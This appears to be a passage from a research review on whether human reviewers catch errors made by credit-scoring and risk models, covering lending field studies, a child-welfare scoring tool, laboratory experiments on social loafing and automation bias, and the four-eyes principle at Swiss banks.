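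Lu and Zhang's main result is a lower default rate on average. This does not by itself show that evaluators caught errors, because a lender can also lower its default rate by refusing more people, including good customers. Lu and Zhang also report more accurate predictions, which makes caution alone a less likely explanation.

Both experiments suggest that what reviewers see on the screen affects whether they catch model errors. A German loan officer who sees only a green or red light isn't shown any reasons for the rating, and so can't notice when those reasons are contradictory.

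### Lenders who could move the score

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 lenders. These were suppliers, not banks, and they offered trade credit, letting customers pay for goods after delivery. They all used Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late. Credit2B gives the supplier a score and a recommended credit line for each customer.

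The researchers designed a slider that started at the model's recommended credit line and that a supplier could move up or down to reflect private knowledge of the customer. A random half of the suppliers received the slider, while the others continued to see only the model's scores and credit lines. Suppliers in both groups could lend more or less than the model recommended, but departures from its recommendations grew 18% more in the group with the slider. The experiment therefore compares two levels of human discretion rather than human decisions with the model's.

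Costello and colleagues tracked how promptly each supplier's customers paid and how their credit scores changed. Suppliers with the slider improved more on both measures than those without it. But the improvement in credit risk came only from very obscure customers, private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms that used social media. Suppliers probably had information about the obscure firms that was missing from the model's data, whereas the data already covered most of what mattered about the others.

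Suppliers also made large adjustments for customers whom rivals were trying to win. For these customers, the slider made credit risk worse than in the control group, but orders grew more. A supplier may accept a higher risk of late payment in return for more sales. Judging these overrides only by whether customers paid would count many of them as mistakes, even though they may have been deliberate and profitable.

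Because assignment was random, it is fairly safe to conclude that discretion caused these changes. But the outcomes are averages over each supplier's customers, so they do not show what share of the model's errors the suppliers corrected. The experiment was also short, and trade credit differs from a bank loan because it carries no explicit interest rate and the supplier also profits from the sale. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

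*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026), a conference poster on consumer loans, supports the idea that reviewers can add information. At Lending Club, the online lender whose loans Green and Chen used, an algorithm set each borrower's interest rate, and some borrowers were then selected at random for verification by a person. Woo and colleagues compared borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles from 2007 to 2020. Those whom a person had verified paid significantly higher rates, and the size of the increase helped predict default beyond what the algorithm's rate predicted.

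A higher rate can itself cause default by making the loan harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a disruption to Lending Club's funding in 2016 to separate this effect from borrowers' existing risk, and concluded that reviewers had mainly identified existing risk. They also think reviewers may have raised some rates out of caution. Their results show that the adjustments contained useful information on average, but they don't show how many were right.

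### A lender that brought its loan officers back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and a model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired experienced officers to make the final decision after seeing the model's recommendation. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the model could no longer offset high risk with high interest. The company also wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information was likely to matter more.

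The model uses over 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or refusal, and an amount, interest rate and term. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer decides and must record the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing about 61% of them. Officers lent an average of 161,846 yuan, about 27% more than the 126,947 yuan the model recommended, and gave borrowers longer terms and lower interest rates. The researchers estimate that the officers' decisions raised the average profit per loan by about 9%, from 12,109 yuan to 13,153 yuan, but lowered the profit on about 43% of the loans.

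The researchers classified the officers' written comments and combined them with company records to find out when officers did better or worse. They measured an officer's contribution as the actual profit minus the estimated profit on the model's terms, as a percentage of the amount lent. The average was 0.21%.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in contribution, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
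| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 |
| Comment discussed the prospects of the business | 14% | +0.22 |
| Comment mentioned support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.46 |
| Comment explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| An existing client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | 5% | −1.00 |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
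| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for data the model had already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Officer approved the loan during the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 |
| Officer approved the loan close to a holiday | 5% | −0.38 |

The first five rows list signs of soft information. One officer noted that a borrower's son supported the family business and might help to repay the loan. The next three concern incentives. An officer may favour someone from the same hometown, and it is harder for officers to visit and supervise the staff who take applications in remote provinces. The company also shows approvals in real time on a large screen in its meeting room, so officers can see when they are falling behind.

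Chen and colleagues interpret the two rows about other loans and requests for data as signs of algorithm aversion. They argue that the model's advantage is greatest in complicated cases, such as borrowers with several lenders, and that an officer who asks for documents the model has already processed does not trust it. One officer told them that more than ten years of experience gave officers better judgement than the model. But asking for a financial statement can also be a sensible way to look for an input error. When the researchers included all the circumstances in one analysis, the effects of these requests and of discussing business prospects were no longer statistically significant. The last two rows are meant to indicate fatigue.

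Until July 2024, the company did not explicitly count loan quality when it evaluated officers. It then began to give equal weight to the number of loans they approved and how many of their recent loans had defaulted. After the change, comments about business prospects and family support were associated with a larger contribution, and hometown ties and remote areas did less damage. But the losses associated with peer pressure, distrust of the model and fatigue grew. A bank that holds officers responsible for defaults may therefore encourage them to use what they know about a borrower, and also to trust their own judgement too much.

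#### What the profit figures leave out

To estimate profit on the model's terms, Chen and colleagues assume that each borrower would have repaid or defaulted just as they did on the officer's terms. Miao Liu of Boston College, in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Liu, 2026), considers this assumption the most troubling part of the study. If an officer increases a loan from 100,000 to 150,000 yuan and the borrower defaults because they cannot afford the larger instalments, the calculation also includes a default on the smaller loan, and so counts part of the officer's mistake against the model.

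The problem is greater where the model recommended refusal. If the borrower defaulted, refusing the loan would have avoided the loss. But Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent the money elsewhere, and they estimate the profit on that lending from the model's suggested amount, the previous month's average interest rate and the repayment record of the borrower the officer approved. The comparison therefore cannot show whether officers were right to override the refusals, which is the most important question for judging whether they catch model errors.

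The company's borrowers also rarely fail to repay the principal in the end. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the collection department may contact a borrower's relatives and business partners. Chen and colleagues had too few real losses to test whether officers made default more or less likely. They repeated the analysis on loans that were unlikely to default, where the assumption matters less, and reached the same conclusions about which circumstances help or harm.

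The study covers only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on applicants it refused. The data therefore omit every case in which an officer turned down a borrower the model had approved. Chen and colleagues say this seldom happened, so the missing applications are mostly ones that both the officer and the model rejected. Liu suggests that the company could report how often officers refused applications the model had approved. He would not worry much about a figure below 5%, but thinks one of 20% to 30% would call for stronger warnings.

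Missing refusals could also exaggerate the value of soft information. Officers who hear something favourable about a borrower are more likely to approve the loan. If they hear something unfavourable, they may refuse, and the case is then missing from the data. The remaining comments therefore come from cases in which an officer was persuaded to lend. The study is useful evidence about when officers' changes raise profit, and weaker evidence that they do so on average. It does not count the errors officers caught.

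### Models that beat officers outright

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) compares a model with loan officers who had no scoring algorithm. It uses more than 30,000 loans that another Chinese small-business lender made between 2011 and 2015. Every borrower paid about the same interest rate, so the officers mainly decided how much to lend. They had the borrower's data and could telephone for more information. Liu trained the model on part of the data. On the rest, using it to shift larger loans to borrowers who were more likely to repay would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%.

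Officers used too little of the data. In the model, 147 variables strongly predicted repayment, but individual officers relied on only 25 to 56, and mostly combined them in a simple additive way. They also overreacted to striking figures, such as a large negative item in the accounts. 28% of defaulters had such an item, compared with 16% of borrowers who repaid, but officers cut loans to these applicants by more than this difference justified.

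Yet the officers also had soft information, which the data did not contain. For each officer, Liu trained a second model to predict that officer's decisions from the recorded data. The part of a decision that this model could not predict was a rough measure of soft information, and it strongly predicted whether the borrower repaid. Officers' reaction to a striking figure made them misjudge the accounts, but it also prompted them to ask the borrower for an explanation and so gather more soft information.

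A person who performs worse than a model can therefore still be a useful reviewer of it if they have knowledge the model lacks and leave its output alone when that knowledge is irrelevant. Liu's study suggests that officers have such knowledge, but it does not test whether they would use it well after seeing a model's recommendation.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) provides a cleaner comparison of humans and an algorithm. An American car lender randomly assigned 140,000 applications either to an algorithm or to human underwriters, who assess applications and set loan terms. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate, a difference of about 1.6 percentage points because nearly a quarter of the loans defaulted. The algorithm also charged higher interest rates.

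This algorithm was a regression equation. Jansen and colleagues explain in their online appendix that underwriters followed written guidelines, which sorted borrowers into tiers with one interest rate each. The two performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. Underwriters did much worse on risky and complex loans, while the algorithm's results changed little. The difference was also larger near the boundaries between tiers, where underwriters had a motive to offer borderline borrowers the better rate because a high price would lose the loan to a competing lender.

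These results are a reason for caution about systems like the German traffic light, which leave difficult cases to people, because underwriters in the American trial performed worst on those loans. But the underwriters saw no algorithmic recommendation, so the trial measured people's average performance when they replace a model, not when they review one. Reviewers also have more to discover in difficult cases, as they did with the obscure firms in the slider experiment.

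The advantage may disappear when conditions change suddenly. Khoei (*When Models Fail*, 2025) compared automated and human underwriting of American car loans before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Lenders do not assign loans to the two methods at random, but some automate a much larger share of applications just above certain credit scores, so Khoei compared borrowers just above these scores with similar borrowers just below them. Before the pandemic, the two methods performed about equally well. After it began, defaults on automated loans rose relative to defaults on loans underwritten by people.

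Human underwriters had started to lend less, for shorter periods and against a smaller share of the car's value. Khoei suggests that they distrusted credit scores inflated by payment holidays and foresaw layoffs in the worst-hit industries. He infers this from the loan terms, since nobody recorded the underwriters' reasoning. In a separate comparison of lenders, loans performed worse at fully automated lenders than at those that used both automated and human underwriting. The rise in defaults was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value.

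A model trained on normal years can make many wrong predictions at once during a crisis, and people may adjust before the lender can retrain it. But Khoei measured defaults, not whether people corrected particular predictions. When lenders that used both methods needed more human judgement, they moved only a modest share of loans to their underwriters, who had little spare time, and hiring more was slow.

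### Staff who saw miscalculated scores

None of these lenders knew in advance which of the model's outputs were wrong. A technical fault in an American child-welfare system gave researchers nearly that information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be at risk. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20, based on government records. It flagged the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, but staff could close such a case without one if a supervisor approved.

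Some scores were wrong because the system retrieved incorrect data, such as a zero where a family had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done up to December 2017. Most displayed scores were right or close to right, but some errors were large enough to add or remove a mandatory flag.

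Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake. They overrode 43% of the mistaken flags (the catch rate) and fewer than 34% of the correct ones. The break-even condition, under which a gap this small would seldom justify the overrides, fits poorly here because staff can have a good reason not to investigate a correctly flagged case, for instance if someone has recently done so. The county never expected them to follow every score.

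Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second. This suggests that staff had recognised real need rather than agreeing with the corrected score by chance. Staff were much less successful with scores that were too high, except in the top band.

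The staff had paid some attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases that it would flag if given correct data, up from 58% before. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff could still resist wrong scores because they heard the call itself, could look up the correct records and had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. Newer staff who had always worked with a score might not do so well.

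Although staff corrected many wrong outputs, they apparently did not discover the fault that caused them. They saw only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed the problem if the tool had also displayed its data, but might equally have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

This study measures error-catching more directly than any of the lending studies, and it does so in real decisions. But it is not a randomised trial, and hotline staff differ from loan officers in what they know and fear. It also cannot show whether the rule about supervisors made staff more or less careful, because the rule applied to every flagged case and no comparable group of staff could close such cases freely.

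A trial under way in commercial banking could provide similar evidence about credit. In *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (2025), Su and colleagues at universities in Hong Kong and mainland China registered a plan to train general-purpose AI models on a bank's past loans and give the resulting assistant to some of its loan officers. Of the 200 officers in the trial, 100 work without the assistant, and two groups of 50 use different versions of it. The trial is due to cover 5,000 applications and end in September 2027. The registry entry, from July 2025, contains no results.

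The researchers plan to record the officer's assessment, the assistant's assessment and the final decision, and to examine whether officers follow the assistant when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. These records could reveal catch rates and false override rates, at least for loans the bank approves. Their main registered outcomes are averages, namely the approval rate and the performance of approved loans.

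### Committees that knew a score was coming

An older randomised trial examined what bank staff do when they expect a model to check their work. BancaMia, a Colombian bank, lends to very small businesses, and its average loan was below $1,300 at the time. A loan officer collects information from each applicant and presents it to a branch committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two other specialists. The committee can approve or refuse the loan, but if it cannot decide, it refers the application to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information, both of which are expensive.

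In *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2013) worked with a bank to introduce a credit score. For some randomly chosen applications, the bank's committee saw the score from the start. For others, it had to make an interim decision first, knowing that all its members would see the score right after. A third group of applications had no score.

Committees that saw the score from the start spent more time on applications and reached a decision more often than committees without one. The loans they approved did not differ in average size or default rate. Committees that expected to see a score later also reached more decisions, and about 75% of that increase came before they saw it, when they knew no more than committees without a score.

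Paravisini and Schoar attribute this to the loan officer's position. The officer has met the applicant and knows things that the other committee members do not, and may be too cautious or too friendly with the borrower. An officer who expects a score to reveal some of this information has less reason to withhold it. The committee can then settle more cases without asking a manager.

Expecting a check thus made these committees more willing to decide, which suggests that people do not always leave the work to whoever comes next. The researchers did not count errors in the interim decisions, however, so the result does not show whether the committees decided correctly. A score also could expose a poor judgement but would not take over the committee's job, whereas a colleague who reviews the file later might also correct the mistake.

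## Laboratory tests of what people do when told that someone else also checks

Psychologists have tested whether people check less carefully when they believe someone else is checking too. None of these experiments involved bankers or loans. Most participants were students, who monitored a simulated chemical plant or aircraft, or searched images for defects. The experiments are still relevant to layered review because the researchers controlled who believed there was a second checker and usually knew where the errors were.

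The main worry is social loafing. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews this research. Loafing tends to be worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when one person's work merely duplicates another's. But working with others can also make people try harder, for instance to outdo a colleague or make up for a weak one.

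### Two people watching one automated system

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), asked 36 people, all but one of them students, to act as operators of a chemical plant. Participants had to order chemicals using mental arithmetic, change coolant by opening valves in the right sequence, and monitor an automated system, all at the same time. The system reported the state of a reaction chamber and what it was about to do, such as lower the temperature. The researchers said the system was reliable but not perfect. To check a report fully, a participant had to click on two readings.

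Some participants worked alone. Others met a crewmate, who monitored the same system from behind a partition, and learned that only the pair's joint result would count. Participants working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 reports, while those with a crewmate checked 85, about 25% fewer. Over the 48-minute session, checking increased slightly among solo participants and decreased slightly among those with a crewmate.

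Together, two crewmates checked 125 reports, 13 more than one person alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. With only 36 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The system also never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many errors they missed.

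*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports how many failures people missed in two experiments where they again monitored an automated system alongside other tasks. Participants worked alone or with a partner. Some of those with a partner expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards, while the others knew that only the team's performance would count. Those with a partner who did not expect individual feedback made significantly fewer checks than solo participants and found 25% fewer failures. Together, the two partners did no better than one person alone. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much as solo participants and found about as many failures, and their teams did better than one person.

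These experiments are the strongest evidence for the critics of layered review. Without individual feedback, having a partner made people miss more errors, and the partner's checking did not make up for the extra misses. But whether the same would happen elsewhere depends largely on how many errors one person finds alone.

### How much a second checker can add

If a reviewer working alone catches 80% of errors, two such reviewers working independently catch 96%, because both miss only 4% (20% of 20%). If each makes less effort because of the other and catches only 60%, both miss 16% (40% of 40%). The pair then catches 84%, still slightly more than the 80% caught by one reviewer working alone.

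| Catch rate of one person alone | Two independent people, no loss of effort | Two independent people, each catching a quarter fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 51% |
| 60% | 84% | 70% |
| 80% | 96% | 84% |
| 89% | 99% | 89% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 92% |

More generally, let *p* be the catch rate of one person alone and *q* the share of it that remains when the person has a partner. The pair catches

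1 − (1 − *qp*)² = 2*qp* − *q*²*p*²,

which is more than *p* only if

*p* < (2*q* − 1) / *q*².

If each person loses a quarter, *q* is 0.75 and the limit is about 89%. A 25% loss cancels the gain from adding a second person only if one person alone would catch about 89% or more of the errors, or if the two tend to miss the same ones. If each person loses half, the limit is zero, and the pair never beats one person working at full effort.

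The formula helps to explain the 2016 result. Solo participants checked 78% of the reports, and those with a crewmate checked 59%. Two people who each check 59% independently would cover 83%, five percentage points more than a solo participant. A study of 36 participants would be unlikely to detect a gain that small. The actual pairs covered 87%. In the 2018 experiments, solo participants may have found nearly all the failures, partners may have missed the same ones, or the gain may have been too small to detect.

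In tasks that resemble credit review more closely, people have caught far fewer than 89% of errors. The participants judging used-car prices overrode 39% of the wrong advice, and the child-welfare staff overrode 43% of the mistaken flags. At these rates, a second independent checker would catch many more errors, even with substantial loafing.

However, credit reviewers are rarely independent, because they usually see the same score, data and form. The form had no field for the German couple's severance pay, so a second person reading the same file would be no more likely to discover it than the first. A reassuring score can also lead both reviewers to accept the same doubtful income figure. Suppose that 20 of 100 errors leave no trace in the file, and that a diligent reviewer finds the other 80. If two reviewers each find only 60 of those 80, and miss the rest independently, together they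 find 75, five fewer than the diligent reviewer finds alone.

A second reviewer also adds false overrides if either reviewer can override the model alone. The reviewer in the earlier example, who overrode 30% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, corrected 30 errors in 1,000 decisions and introduced 90. Two such reviewers would correct 51 and introduce 171. If both had to agree to override the model, they would correct nine and introduce nine.

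Under the four-eyes principle, either of two approvers can stop a loan the model recommends, but both must agree to grant one the model would refuse. A second approver therefore gives the bank another chance to catch a wrong approval but makes a wrong refusal harder to reverse.

Adding still more people may reduce reliability. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which loafing lowers individual reliability by about 15% with each person added. Crews of two or three are then more reliable than one person, but larger crews are less reliable.

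### Crews with the same faulty assistant

Two people who rely on the same automated assistant may miss the same errors. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated assistant announced events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. It failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. The students knew that the assistant could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the instruments and solved multiplication problems.

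*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reports that the students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six false instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone on either measure.

If two people each miss about 31% of the unannounced events independently, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The co-pilots evidently reduced misses by much less than this. They may have made less effort, concentrated on their sums or trusted the assistant as much as the pilots did. Skitka recorded errors but not how often each person looked at the instruments, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

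Another experiment in the same report suggests that the assistant itself caused many of the misses. Among 80 students who all worked alone, those without an assistant missed an average of 0.18 of six events, while those with an assistant that failed to announce the same events missed 2.44. Yet the assistant improved overall performance, from about 84% correct responses to 89%, because it was usually right. Similarly, a good credit model could improve a bank's decisions on average while two reviewers in succession overlooked the cases in which the model was wrong.

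Skitka also tried several ways of making the students more careful, whether they flew alone or in crews. Those who learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had ordinary training. Telling students that they *must* verify instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying "Verify" beside each one. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

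### One check after another

Experiments in which one person checks after another are closer to a bank's procedure. Cymek and Dietrich Manzey reported two such experiments in *Sequential Human Redundancy* (2022). Their participants checked the quality of chemical products while doing two other tasks. Some did the quality check alone, and others were the first or second of two people to do it.

In one experiment, the second checker couldn't see the first one's verdicts, and neither reduced their effort. In the other, second checkers saw the verdicts of a partner who was almost always right. They verified far fewer products than people working alone and missed more of the defects that their partner had overlooked. They did not use the time they saved to work harder on their other tasks. First checkers again did not reduce their effort, perhaps because a colleague could now see how well they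 had done. Cymek reports that pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

The 2022 results therefore support only part of the critics' argument. The second person checked less carefully when they could see a reliable first verdict, but two checks were still safer than one.

Cymek's 2024 experiments repeated the comparison without competing tasks. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, and tried not to mark the letter F. One image in ten contained an E. The images stayed blurred until participants moved the mouse over them, so the software could record how much of each image they inspected and for how long. The blind experiment had 60 participants and the one with visible marks had 57.

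In the visible condition, the marks shown to second inspectors came from the software, not a real partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, and none appeared in the last quarter, which contained nine targets. The table gives that experiment's results for the last quarter only, because only then could second inspectors find a target that their supposed partner had missed.

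| Share of targets found | Blind | First inspector's marks visible |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 40% | 36% |
| First inspector | 50% | 44% |
| Second inspector | 46% | 34% |
| Both inspectors together | 71% | 67% |

In the blind experiment, inspectors with a partner made as much effort as those working alone, and pairs did slightly better than the roughly 65% that Cymek expected from two independent people. In the visible experiment, second inspectors averaged 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference from first inspectors was statistically significant. Second inspectors did not find significantly fewer targets than people working alone.

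The groups had only about 20 people each, and Cymek chose the sample size to detect large differences, so a moderate loss of effort could have gone unnoticed. Cymek also formed the "pairs" afterwards, by combining the results of first and second inspectors who had worked separately. In the visible experiment, the second inspector in each pair had therefore reacted to a script rather than to the first inspector's real findings.

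Pairs detected more than solo inspectors but also made more false alarms, averaging 3.0 across the 320 images in the blind experiment, compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors. Second inspectors who saw marks averaged only 0.4 false alarms of their own. They seem to have become more reluctant to add a mark. The same reluctance would be useful in a credit officer whose overrides are mostly wrong, but harmful in one who often notices real problems.

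The supposed partner in this experiment overlooked targets but never marked anything wrongly, so second inspectors had to find missed targets and never had to reject a mark. A credit officer often has to reject a loan officer's mistaken proposal, which is already written down with reasons.

Second checkers also seem more likely to loaf when the first checker turns out to be reliable. In a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, which Cymek summarises, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, while people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In Bertović's research on ultrasonic tests of copper parts, the first inspector found only 66% of the flaws. Telling second inspectors that this colleague was very experienced did not make them find fewer flaws, presumably because they could see the colleague's mistakes. Bertović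 also found that people who expected a second inspection to follow their own detected as many flaws as people who worked alone.

### When the first inspector is a machine

In banks, a model often assesses a credit application before a person does. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested a similar arrangement in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), in which 42 students searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others were told that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The marks showed every defect for the first three-quarters of the session, but missed five in the last quarter.

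Students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of these five defects (85%), while those who followed the robot found 3.30 (66%). The result is fragile because the reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

The two groups uncovered about the same area of each board, spent about the same time on it, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and sense of responsibility. The researchers suggest that students with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If credit reviewers do the same, a bank could not detect the problem by recording how long they keep a file open or which documents they view.

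The students with the robot may have searched less attentively because they felt less responsible, which would be social loafing in the strict sense, but they may also have come to trust the robot or been distracted by its red marks. The experiment had no group that knew the robot had inspected the boards but couldn't see its marks. For a bank that wants to know whether staff will catch a model's errors, the cause may matter less than the five missed defects. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because making people feel responsible does little to stop a mark from distracting them.

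### Feedback, accountability and blind second checks

Expecting individual feedback removed the loss in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, but other ways of holding people responsible have had mixed results. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with electronic displays in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change what they did, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The second finding is a correlation, so it may only show that conscientious pilots are both more careful and more likely to feel responsible.

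*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students used an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors unless the researchers had made them accountable, so accountability seemed to help.

Individual feedback is harder to arrange in lending, where many mistakes are discovered late or never. Airports face a similar problem because real weapons are rare. They insert fake threats into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to make screeners better at finding real ones. A bank could similarly plant files with known errors and tell each reviewer how many they had caught.

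Hiding the first verdict is the other remedy researchers have tested. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it, and much of credit review involves analysis.

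Evidence from real professionals is less decisive. Cymek cites a study of Dutch breast screening in which two radiologists read each mammogram. They found slightly more cancers when the second reader could not see the first one's conclusion, but also raised slightly more false alarms. In her own 2024 experiments, pairs found almost the same share of targets whether or not the second person could see the first one's marks.

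In a blind check at a bank, the credit officer would judge the application before reading the loan officer's proposal. The bank would also have to withhold the model's score until the credit officer has recorded a first opinion, as the researchers did with the German savings bank's advisers, because a score that both officers see can lead them to the same mistake. A blind check takes more time, and loan officers are useful partly because they can tell the credit officer things that are not in the data. The credit officer would need those facts without the loan officer's recommendation, and the two can be hard to separate in a written case for a loan.

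### How far the results apply to lending

If bank staff behave like the laboratory participants, the credit officer is more likely than the loan officer to reduce their effort. The loan officer signs a proposal that a colleague will read, much like the first checkers in the 2022 experiment, who kept up their effort. The credit officer receives proposals that are usually sound, and second checkers relaxed under that condition. The Colombian loan committees fit the prediction for loan officers, since they settled more cases when they knew that a score would follow. Only lenders' own records can show whether loan officers elsewhere respond similarly to a second approver.

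The size of any effect in a bank is hard to predict. Participants in the experiments typically worked for an hour or two on an unfamiliar task, for a small payment or course credit. Cymek said in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* that researchers need to test skilled workers in real workplaces. Participants know that someone is watching them, which may make them more diligent than staff on a long, routine shift. But bank staff put their names to decisions and may have to explain a bad loan, so they could loaf less than students whose individual results nobody will examine.

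Effort may help less in credit review than in these experiments. An E is either in a blurred image or not, and a person who looks longer will usually find more of them. A reviewer who studies a loan file longer may find a mistyped income, but may also find reasons to reject a correct score. If a credit officer's overrides do more harm than good, a lazy officer who accepts every score costs the bank less than a diligent one.

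The laboratory partners also did the same work with the same information. People loaf less when a task is difficult and they think their contribution is needed, according to research that Cymek reviews. A credit officer who knows an industry well, or who sees the bank's other loans to the same customer, can add something the loan officer cannot. A credit officer who only rereads the loan officer's form is in much the same position as the laboratory participants.

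## Bank records on ratings and loans that need a second approval

Two studies have used bank records to examine the four-eyes principle, and their results seem to conflict. At six Swiss banks, loan officers who needed a credit officer's approval proposed more favorable ratings for their clients, and the credit officers' corrections did not make the ratings more informative. At a major European bank, requiring a second approval for riskier mortgages cut their default rate by more than half. In both settings, the loan officer gained from lending more and the credit officer did not. In the laboratory experiments on social loafing, by contrast, both partners wanted to find the errors.

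### How a small Swiss firm gets its rating

In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) analysed 10,568 ratings that 580 loan officers gave to 3,661 small firms between 2006 and 2013. The officers worked at six small or medium-sized regional banks that all used the same rating model. A firm's rating affects the terms a bank can offer. If the rating worsens during a loan, the bank may raise the interest rate, ask for more collateral or recall the loan.

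A rating takes up to five steps:

1. The model turns the firm's accounts, age and repayment record into a quantitative score between 0 (most likely to default) and 1 (least likely).
2. The loan officer answers seven questions about the firm's management and the outlook for its business and industry, on a scale from below average to above average. The model converts the answers into a qualitative score.
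3. The model combines the two scores into a calculated rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). The loan officer's answers make no difference for firms with a quantitative score below about 0.75. Their influence then grows, and above 0.875 only the answers can change the rating.
4. The loan officer may override the calculated rating by any number of notches, up or down, but must file a report with the reasons. A reason as vague as "bank-specific reasons" is acceptable.
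5. If the bank's rules require approval, a credit officer reviews the whole file and either accepts the proposed rating or corrects it. Otherwise the loan officer's proposal is final.

The calculated rating is therefore a mixture of the firm's figures and the loan officer's opinion, and the credit officer has to judge both.

Loan officers know in advance whether a rating needs a second approval, because that depends on their rank and on how much the bank has at risk with the client. About 77% of the ratings needed one. Brown and colleagues wanted to study how review affects loan officers' behaviour, so they left out six other banks where an override automatically triggered a review. At those banks, the loan officers' behaviour would have determined who was reviewed.

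All six banks rewarded loan officers for how much they lent, through either a bonus or performance reviews. Credit officers' performance reviews took some account of how sound the loans were, and their pay and promotion did not depend on volume.

### Higher ratings when someone else must approve

Brown and colleagues measured each loan officer's own contribution to a rating by comparing the proposed rating with what the model would have produced if the officer had answered "average" to every question and made no override. The difference averaged 0.28 notches when a credit officer had to approve the rating and 0.06 notches when nobody did. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clients and between loan officers, the gap was about 0.2 notches, equivalent to raising one rating in five by a full notch.

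The gap was smallest, at about 0.1 notches, for firms with weak finances, whose rating a loan officer could raise only with an override. It was largest, at 0.26 notches, for firms with strong finances, where favourable answers were enough to raise the rating.

These figures are observational. Clients whose ratings needed approval had almost the same quantitative scores as the others but were larger firms. More seriously, three of the banks required approval for at least 90% of ratings and two for almost none, so the comparison is largely between banks, which may also have differed in how they paid or managed their staff.

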